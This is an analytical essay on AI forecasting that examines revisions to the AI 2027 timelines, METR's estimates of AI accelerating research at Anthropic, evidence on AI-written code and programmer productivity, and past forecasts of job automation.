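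A note added to AI 2027 in November 2025 explains that the year in the title was only the most likely year for AGI to arrive, and that the median forecasts were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median because AGI could still be decades away but can't arrive in the past, which gives the distribution a long late tail. Someone could give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably come after 2029.

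The team has also forecast several milestones. In April 2025 the main one was a *superhuman coder*. Later forecasts used the *automated coder*, a slightly easier milestone that is reached when the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A *superhuman AI researcher* arrives when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. *Top-expert-dominating AI*, the closest to what others call AGI, is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental work.

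In April 2025, Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2030. The table gives later medians from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
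| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last change was bigger than it looks, because replacing researchers is harder than replacing programmers. In August, Kokotajlo saw only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and Lifland didn't expect even an automated coder until 2030.

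The uncertainty around the medians is also large. In August, Lifland's 80% interval for the arrival of an automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Since then, the forecasts have been conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Before August, the forecasters had not decided whether to allow for a slowdown.

### From a time horizon to a date

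For *AI 2027*, the team extended METR's time horizons until they were long enough for a superhuman coder. One version of the model assumed that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a detailed critique of this assumption. If the first doubling takes T months, the total time for any number of doublings is less than:

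T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, for example, the horizon becomes infinite within 45 months, wherever it starts. Ten doublings take about 29.3 months and twenty take about 39.5. A starting horizon a thousand times shorter requires ten more doublings, which would delay the result by only about ten months, compared with 45 months if the doubling time were constant. The current horizon therefore had little influence on this version of the forecast, even though METR's measurements seemed to be its basis. The critique also pointed out mistakes in the code and a published graph that didn't match the model.

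The team accepted some of these criticisms and corrected the model, but it defended the idea that doublings get faster. An AI that can do one-month projects may need few new skills to do two-month projects, and an AI that matched people on projects of any length would have an infinite horizon. These are good reasons to expect faster doublings eventually, but they don't show when the speedup will start or why each doubling should take 10% less time than the one before.

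Lifland and Kokotajlo later acknowledged the error in the graph. Lifland had never fully trusted the model, which predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, while his own median was 2030. In an August 2026 post for the AI Futures Project, he wrote that 2030 now looked closer to the truth.

In December 2025 the team published a replacement, the AI Futures Model. It tracks *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in methods. To get a date, the team has to decide how much effective compute an automated coder needs, and it first used time horizons to do so. In April, Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought necessary, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons kept doubling every four months, this change alone would make the date about six months earlier. He had also lowered his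 estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, mostly because of new METR data.

By August the team thought this method had serious weaknesses, because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. Lifland and colleagues therefore added a method based on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would give an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The first row of the table gives this result, and each other row changes one input.

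| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift from an automated coder | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |

Today's uplift matters far more than the uplift required, but the evidence about it is poor. Kokotajlo took 1.04 as a rough lower bound from a METR study of programmers, while Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in a survey. METR (2026) had judged a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report to be weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and question framing.

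The team's other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The team extends that relationship and guesses how much the company will be earning when it has an automated coder.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had produced the estimates, but Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its team may have unconsciously favored values that confirmed their views, although they tried not to look at the results before choosing them.

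### Grading the scenario

The team also compares *AI 2027* with what has happened since. For each numerical prediction, it calculates how fast reality moved relative to the scenario, then averages the results. The average pace for 2025 was 65%, which means that a year of real progress covered about eight months of the scenario.

Some predictions were much more accurate than others. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the team averaged within categories first. Averaging all 15 individually would have given 75% of the predicted pace. METR's time horizons were growing at 66% of the pace shown on the faulty graph, or 104% of the pace in a central run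 of the original model.

In August the team estimated that overall progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Part of the rise may have come from the team dropping some older predictions from its grading, including those for benchmark scores in mid-2025. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

A single percentage isn't enough to predict when superintelligence will arrive. In AI 2027, progress at the fictional company OpenBrain speeds up sharply during 2027 because its AI takes over the research. Real progress could match the early chapters and then fall years behind if AI helps researchers less than the scenario predicts.

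### How much AI speeds up AI research

Better AI can help researchers build the next AI sooner, and that AI can speed up their work further. Suppose a milestone is eight years away at the old pace, and each year's worth of progress makes research 10% faster. The second year's worth then takes 1/1.1 years, the third takes 1/1.1², and all eight take 5.9 years. If each year's worth makes research 30% faster, all eight take 3.8 years. After the first year's worth of progress, research would be going 1.1 or 1.3 times as fast as at the start. That difference would be hard to measure, but it moves the date by about two years.

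Computing power and a shortage of easy ideas both weaken this feedback. AI improves because companies use more computing power and researchers find better methods. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster researchers would have to work for AI progress to double. If methods normally account for half to two-thirds of progress, they have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress.

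Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labor and experiments matter equally, so discoveries increase with the square root of labor. Researchers would then need to work four to nine times as fast to find better methods two to three times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she estimates that they would need to work around ten times as fast, though it could be substantially more or less.

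Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold speed-up, which is consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. But by the same arithmetic, if AI only makes researchers twice as fast, methods improve about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress is only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast.

Between August and October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

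The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which growth was 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

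METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

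Google DeepMind may have seen something similar. According to DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026), the company's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in late November that its Gemini AI models had recently improved because of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors. But an executive's explanation of his own company's success is weaker evidence than an outside investigation.

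The amount of code AI writes is a poor measure of acceleration. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but acknowledged that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could explain what METR saw as a single jump in capability, with Mythos, on an otherwise unchanged trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this a valid reading of the public data but thinks the unreleased models in METR's analysis rule it out. The estimated acceleration also depends on where an analyst puts the break in the trend. In April, Anthropic had estimated its acceleration at 1.86 times with a break at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times with a break at the next model, Opus 4.6.

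The acceleration could also be temporary. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project mentioned rumors of unused improvements in pretraining that might push progress above trend in 2026. If Anthropic was catching up on such a backlog, as OpenAI may have been, the pace should fall once the backlog runs out. Earlier in the year, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much. By November he was extrapolating Anthropic's internal data to near-full automation of its research by the end of 2027.

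### When revision is a good sign

METR's report was the biggest reason for the AI Futures Project's November forecast. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale). That was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who made the team's most aggressive forecast, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

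Changing a forecast after a surprise like this is reasonable, but it can also mean that the original forecast contained little information. One check is whether the changes are predictable. If Kokotajlo had known in January that he would choose an earlier date in April, he should have chosen it in January. A good forecaster's revisions should therefore go in both directions, as the team's have.

Another check is how much the forecasts move in total. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed that if people respond to evidence correctly, the squared changes in their probability for an event will add up, on average, to p(1 − p) by the time the answer is known, where p is their first probability. Starting from 50%, the total should average 0.25. One move from 50% to 80% contributes 0.09, well below that average. Someone who moves between 50% and 80% six times has reached 0.54 and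 is probably reacting to noise. The AI Futures Project has reversed direction only once since it published *AI 2027*, so this test could hardly have detected an overreaction yet.

It also matters whether forecasters can say which belief was wrong. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did this after being wrong in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen good arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps with an eight-hour time horizon by August, but that it had not happened. He later found that he had underestimated AI on software tasks that are easy to check. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he had expected time horizons on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's, but they seemed to be about 20 times as long. Other people can check an error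 like that more easily than they can check Kokotajlo's decision that an automated coder needs a one-year horizon instead of a three-year one.

The model's error in November is more worrying than its changing dates. The team was forecasting only three months ahead, and the error was in how much AI speeds up research, the part of the model that matters most for what happens after coding is automated. To get a new date, the team kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. But the model had given such futures a very low probability, so this date relies on an unusual subset of its results. The team looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

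It also tried simpler methods, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these use Anthropic's data or its employees' reports, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. The surprise also depends on METR's central estimate. If Anthropic's progress was 1.3 times as fast, and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, then AI sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.2, which is within the 1.15 to 1.3 range Greenblatt had expected for the year.

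*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz worries that some people are overreacting, and he thinks many of them should have changed their minds months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster progress. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. His criticism seems too harsh, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and people had a reason to discount its account until outsiders had seen the data.

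### What Kokotajlo foresaw in 2021

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster began with *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario he wrote in August 2021. Nardo (2026) reviews the scenario in *Forecasting alpha is running out* and finds that most of its technical claims held up. Kokotajlo expected text predictors to become chatbots, then to write out their reasoning, and then to work as agents. He also expected AI companies to earn enough by 2023 to pay for training runs costing more than $100 million.

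He did worse on politics and culture. He predicted a big surge in AI propaganda but now thinks it was smaller than he had feared. He expected the internet to split into separate ideological worlds. He also expected AI persuasion to shift people's political views, and says he was probably wrong about that. *AI 2027* also wrongly predicted that China would centralize its AI companies and computing power by mid-2026. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

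Nardo argues that forecasters like Kokotajlo predicted AI capabilities well because they took straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously when others thought the implications sounded like science fiction. No such graph can show who will influence Donald Trump's views on AI, or whether the United States and China will negotiate. This fits Wise's finding that predictions of a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions of the technology itself.

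Some evidence counts against Nardo's view. *AI 2027* lists sweeping export controls on AI chips, a political prediction, among the 2021 scenario's successes. Two scenarios that share an author are also a small sample, and nobody has measured whether their political predictions were harder to get right than their technical ones.

Still, political decisions could soon affect the pace of AI more than they did in 2021. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that while METR was investigating Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no substantial slowdown, so if one happens, nobody will be able to tell whether those dates would have been right.

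## Have forecasts about programming come true?

Many predictions about AI, including those about how much it will speed up its own development, assume that it already makes programmers far more productive. Programming is also the easiest place to check such claims, because AI is more advanced there than in most other work and programmers keep a dated record of almost every change they make.

### Whose code, and by when?

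On March 10, 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" within three to six months and might be writing "essentially all" of it within twelve. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he expected programmers to keep deciding what an app should do, how to design it and whether it was secure. He thought this would make people more productive until AI took over those decisions too.

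Amodei's forecast has a number and a deadline, but he didn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it. Fortune (2025) took him to mean all the code anyone produces, and its photo caption replaced "may" with "will" in the twelve-month prediction.

If he meant all code, he was wrong. In February 2026, five months after the deadline, METR (2026) put the share of commits (recorded changes) on the code-sharing site GitHub that came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, at about 4%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects at 224 organizations, which should be early adopters. By the end of the period studied, 17% of their pull requests (proposed code changes) showed traces of AI. Both figures are too low, because the first covers a single tool and much AI-written code carries no label, but the undercount would have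 to be very large for the true share to be 90%.

Amodei's forecast was more accurate if he meant Anthropic's own code. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (October 2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines merged into Anthropic's shared codebase, and around 90% on a few teams. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a share of over 80% for May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025. Anthropic reported in its stock-market listing documents that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions in September 2026 (LeMagIT, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026).

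| Which code | Around the deadline (autumn 2025) | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All code, everywhere | Far below 90% | No evidence that it had reached 90% |
| Code merged at Anthropic | About 50% | Over 90% |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Closer to 90% than to 50% | Over 90% |

On the middle reading, the share probably passed 90% between May and September 2026, 14 to 18 months after the forecast rather than the three to six Amodei predicted. He was right that AI would go from writing almost none of Anthropic's code to writing nearly all of it, but he expected this to happen about three times as fast as it did. That fits Todd's finding that company leaders' forecasts tended to come true late. In October 2025, Greenblatt estimated that it would take nine to 15 months from the forecast, which was closer but probably also slightly early.

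Anthropic made stronger claims in informal statements than in written ones. In October 2025 Amodei called his forecast "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this applied to many teams but not uniformly. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, put the company-wide share at "pretty much 100%" in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted. Four months later, the company's figure was just over 80%.

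The 90% in the filing is a share of contributions, which can differ from the share of lines. If AI writes five changes of 180 lines each and people write five of 20 lines each, AI has written 90% of the lines but only half of the changes.

Neither share measures how much more the company gets done. Greenblatt guessed that even at 90%, Anthropic's engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people produce a lot of code that they would not otherwise have bothered to write. One reader objected that engineers are still responsible for whatever they merge, and said that a gain of less than fourfold would be surprising.

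Anthropic's later figures support Greenblatt's distinction, though not his exact number. *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (金融界, 2026) reports from the filing that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Yet METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast.

### The trial that found a slowdown

In July 2025, two months before Amodei's deadline, METR published an experiment whose result almost nobody had predicted. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour.

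Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Becker and colleagues then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the programmer could use AI on each task. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or pull requests, which AI can increase without anyone getting more done. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by having the programmers define their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI.

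The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took an average of two hours each. They were allowed to use AI on 136 of the tasks but not on the other 110. When AI was allowed, they could choose whether to use it, and most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues asked outside experts to predict the result and offered most of them up to $50 for accuracy.

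| Source of estimate | Effect of AI on time taken | Time for a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| The programmers, beforehand | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| The programmers, afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time. The trial is therefore strong evidence against the time savings that the experts predicted, and weaker evidence that AI slowed these programmers down at all. The programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged whether AI would help, even after weeks of using it.

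Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it when it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, which left AI less to add. The projects were large and complex, and they depended on unwritten knowledge that AI lacked. The AI was unreliable, and the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Screen recordings showed that when the programmers could use AI, they spent less time writing code and looking things up, but they spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them.

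Becker and colleagues warned against generalizing their result to newer projects, less familiar code or better AI. One participant wrote in a LessWrong post, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, that he had kept tasks out of the study when they seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. He thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

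### What the follow-up changed

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. This time, AI cut the time taken by 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were withholding tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Other participants ran several AI agents at once and couldn't tell how long each task had taken.

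Nobody can measure the tasks that people withheld, but an outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tries to estimate how much they matter. Under assumptions chosen to favor AI, it estimates a speed-up of about 20%, which is about half the time saving that the experts had predicted for the weaker tools of early 2025.

The follow-up makes it likely that AI was speeding up these programmers by early 2026, but it can't show by how much. It doesn't contradict the first trial's other finding, that people can misjudge AI's effect on their own speed by almost 40 percentage points.

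### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's pull requests rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, the tenth month after the announcement. By then the company was labeling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, so at least one company besides Anthropic had reached something like Amodei's figure.

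He and colleagues estimated how much of the increase came from AI by comparing each developer's output before and after the developer first used it. They then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, reaching about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026. AI may have caused that too, for example through automated reviewers, so its full effect was to multiply output by between 1.5 and 2.09.

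Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. Two other statistical methods give average gains of only 14% and 18%, though He and colleagues think those methods attribute some of AI's effect to the passage of time.

People don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

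The study also helps explain METR's slowdown. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from no effect. The programmers METR studied worked on projects that were ten years old on average.

The extra code doubled the load on each reviewer, the colleague who normally reads a change before it goes live. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with written comments from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But the reversal rate doesn't measure whether code that works today will be hard to maintain in two years.

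He et al. regard their result as an upper bound for the industry. The company had many new projects and didn't limit what developers could spend on AI. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

### Seventeen times the code, 30% more releases

A pull request is only a step toward usable software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that complete a task on their own. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

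| Measure of activity | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, and releases, the finished versions that developers publish, rose by 30%. If AI wrote all of the extra lines of code, it wrote 16.3 of every 17.3 lines, or 94%. A group of developers could therefore have AI write more than 90% of its code, the share Amodei forecast, while releasing only 30% more software.

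Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with weak links. Each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing changes or preparing a release. If people can't easily replace that effort with more code, extra code piles up in front of them. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At one stage, with code A and human effort H counting equally, output is:

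Y = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If A and H both start at 1 and only A doubles, output rises by 21%. If A grows 17-fold, output rises by 26%, and even unlimited code would add hardly any more. The equal weights are only for illustration, and the full model has several stages, but the example shows why better code-writing could soon stop raising output unless AI also takes over the later stages.

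The number of releases is also an imperfect measure, because each release might contain more than before. Demirer and colleagues therefore looked at what people use. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen on the Apple and Google app stores, as has the number of new extensions for the Chrome browser, with little change on SourceForge, a software download site. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies build for themselves, where much of the benefit could be.

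Writing code was one of several constraints on software, and the others matter more now that AI has eased this one. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly goes further, arguing that writing code was never what held software back. If that were strictly true, making code easier to write would not have increased releases at all.

### Hours saved on work nobody needed

Time saved is as hard to interpret as code written. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart of her data in one hour, and it would have taken ten hours by hand. Without AI, she would have made a simple chart in two hours, and it would have served her almost as well, so AI saved her closer to one hour than nine. Epoch AI treats its estimates of engineers' time savings as upper bounds because without AI people would build less or build something different.

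METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. Under one wording, respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027.

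Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's staff, who knew about the slowdown in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

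AI tools can also create extra work for people other than the one who saved time. Scientific American describes engineers finishing software that colleagues had half-built with AI, and open-source maintainers sorting through poor AI-written submissions. A survey in which people report their own speed would miss this extra work.

### Software claims as premises

Claims about programming are often the first step in a larger argument. The argument is that AI writes nearly all the code at leading companies, so their programmers are many times as productive, so they will deliver far more useful software, and other industries will follow. The objection is that these steps are forecasts or loose readings of the data, so someone who treats them as facts will be too confident in the conclusion. If each of the four steps has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all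 four are true is only 41%.

In the summer of 2025, the objection was strong even against the first two steps. The main evidence that AI would soon write nearly all code was a claim by an executive at a company that sold AI, and METR's trial suggested that AI made experienced programmers slower.

The first step now holds for Anthropic and at least one other company, though not for software in general. The evidence also supports a weaker version of the second step. AI makes many programmers more productive, probably by tens of percent to a factor of two in the settings researchers have studied, and not by the factor of ten or more that counts of code might suggest. Demirer and colleagues' results support only a small part of the third step, since releases rose much less than code and use of new apps didn't rise at all. These studies provide no evidence on whether other industries will follow,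 and programming may be a poor guide to them because it has unusually good training data and quick tests.

Some skeptical premises are also out of date. People can no longer assume that AI slows down experienced programmers, or that no serious company would let AI write most of its code. The newer studies will become outdated too. The data in He and colleagues' study end in April 2026, and Demirer and colleagues published in May, so neither study covers the models released since then.

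A premise about what AI can do avoids some of these problems, because it doesn't depend on how people count code. Sarma and colleagues suggest that policymakers reconsider their longer timelines once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. METR's 27-hour horizon is shorter than that, although Greenblatt's estimates suggest that AI may already be able to complete such projects when the results are easy to check.

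The next forecast to test is Amodei's less famous 2025 prediction that AI would eventually take over the decisions he expected programmers to keep at first. If the weak-link explanation is right, large gains in delivered software depend much more on AI making those decisions than on it writing the last 10% of the code. The company that He and colleagues studied had already handed much of its reviewing to AI, but people there still chose what to build.

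## Can effects on jobs be predicted?

AI has changed programming more than almost any other occupation, but even there, the evidence about its effect on finished software is much weaker than the evidence about its effect on code. Employment is harder still to predict, because even someone who knew exactly what AI could do in 2030 would have to guess how employers, customers and workers would respond.

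### From a task to a job

AI's net effect on the number of jobs depends on a chain of steps. AI first becomes able to do some of a job's tasks. Firms then decide whether to use it for them. If they do, their costs may fall, and if they cut prices as a result, customers may buy more. New tasks also appear, such as checking AI's output.

Forecasters often multiply the probabilities of the steps in such a chain. Suppose a forecaster sees a 70% chance that AI will be able to do most call-center work by 2030. If it can, she sees a 50% chance that most call centers will adopt it and, if they do, a 50% chance that adoption will cut their staff by at least a fifth. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.175, or 17.5%.

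Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. People often estimate each step separately instead, which gives the wrong answer when the steps are correlated. Suppose AI is equally likely to improve quickly or slowly. If it improves quickly, the three steps have chances of 100%, 80% and 80%. If it improves slowly, they have chances of 40%, 20% and 20%. The averages are 70%, 50% and 50%, which multiply to 17.5%. But the chance of all three steps is 64% with fast progress and 1.6% with slow progress, which averages to about 33%, nearly twice as high.

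The product also covers only one route to the outcome. Call centers might stop hiring because managers expect AI to do the work soon, even if it never does, or they might lose customers to a new company that never employed agents. If there is a 10% chance that such routes lead to staff cuts when the first route doesn't, the total probability rises from 17.5% to about 26%.

Demand can even turn a loss of jobs into a gain. Suppose AI cuts the labor needed to serve each customer by 30%, and the price falls by 20%. The effect on jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Employment as a multiple of its old level is:

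0.7 × 0.8^(−ε)

Employment falls by 22% if the elasticity is 0.5, rises by 9% if it is 2, and stays the same if it is about 1.6. The elasticity can't be determined from a list of the tasks AI can do.

### 47% of jobs, and other famous forecasts

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers labeled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to extend the labels to 702 occupations, based on data about how much each one needed abilities they expected machines to lack, such as originality, persuasion and dexterity. They called an occupation high-risk if its estimated probability of automation was above 70%.

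Frey and Osborne's 47% was their estimate of the share of US jobs that could potentially be automated, perhaps within a decade or two. They wrote that they were not estimating how many would be, but many people repeated the number as a forecast of job losses. Because the estimate is about the first step in the chain, what machines could do, the growth in US employment from about 136 million in 2013 to nearly 160 million in 2025 doesn't refute it.

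The estimate also treated everyone in an occupation alike. In a 2016 study for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn instead used data on the tasks individual workers reported doing. People with the same job title often did quite different things, and many had tasks that were hard to automate. Accounting for these differences lowered the estimated share of US jobs at high risk to 9%.

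Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations is easier to check than their total, and parts of it now look wrong. Their model gave telemarketers a 99% chance of being automatable, but graphic designers only 8% and developers of software applications 4%. They assumed originality would protect a job more than it has. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs now sees AI hurting employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and tech.

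Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Both periods have now passed. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had meant only reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

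Reading images took up only 36% of radiologists' time in a study of three hospitals, which the writer Deena Mousa cites in a 2025 essay for the magazine Works in Progress. Hinton made a forecast about this one task and drew a conclusion about the whole profession from it. Doctors may also order more scans if they become cheaper and faster to read.

In May 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. US unemployment was 4.2% when he spoke and 4.0% in November 2026. In a labor force of around 170 million, a 10% rate would mean about ten million more unemployed people.

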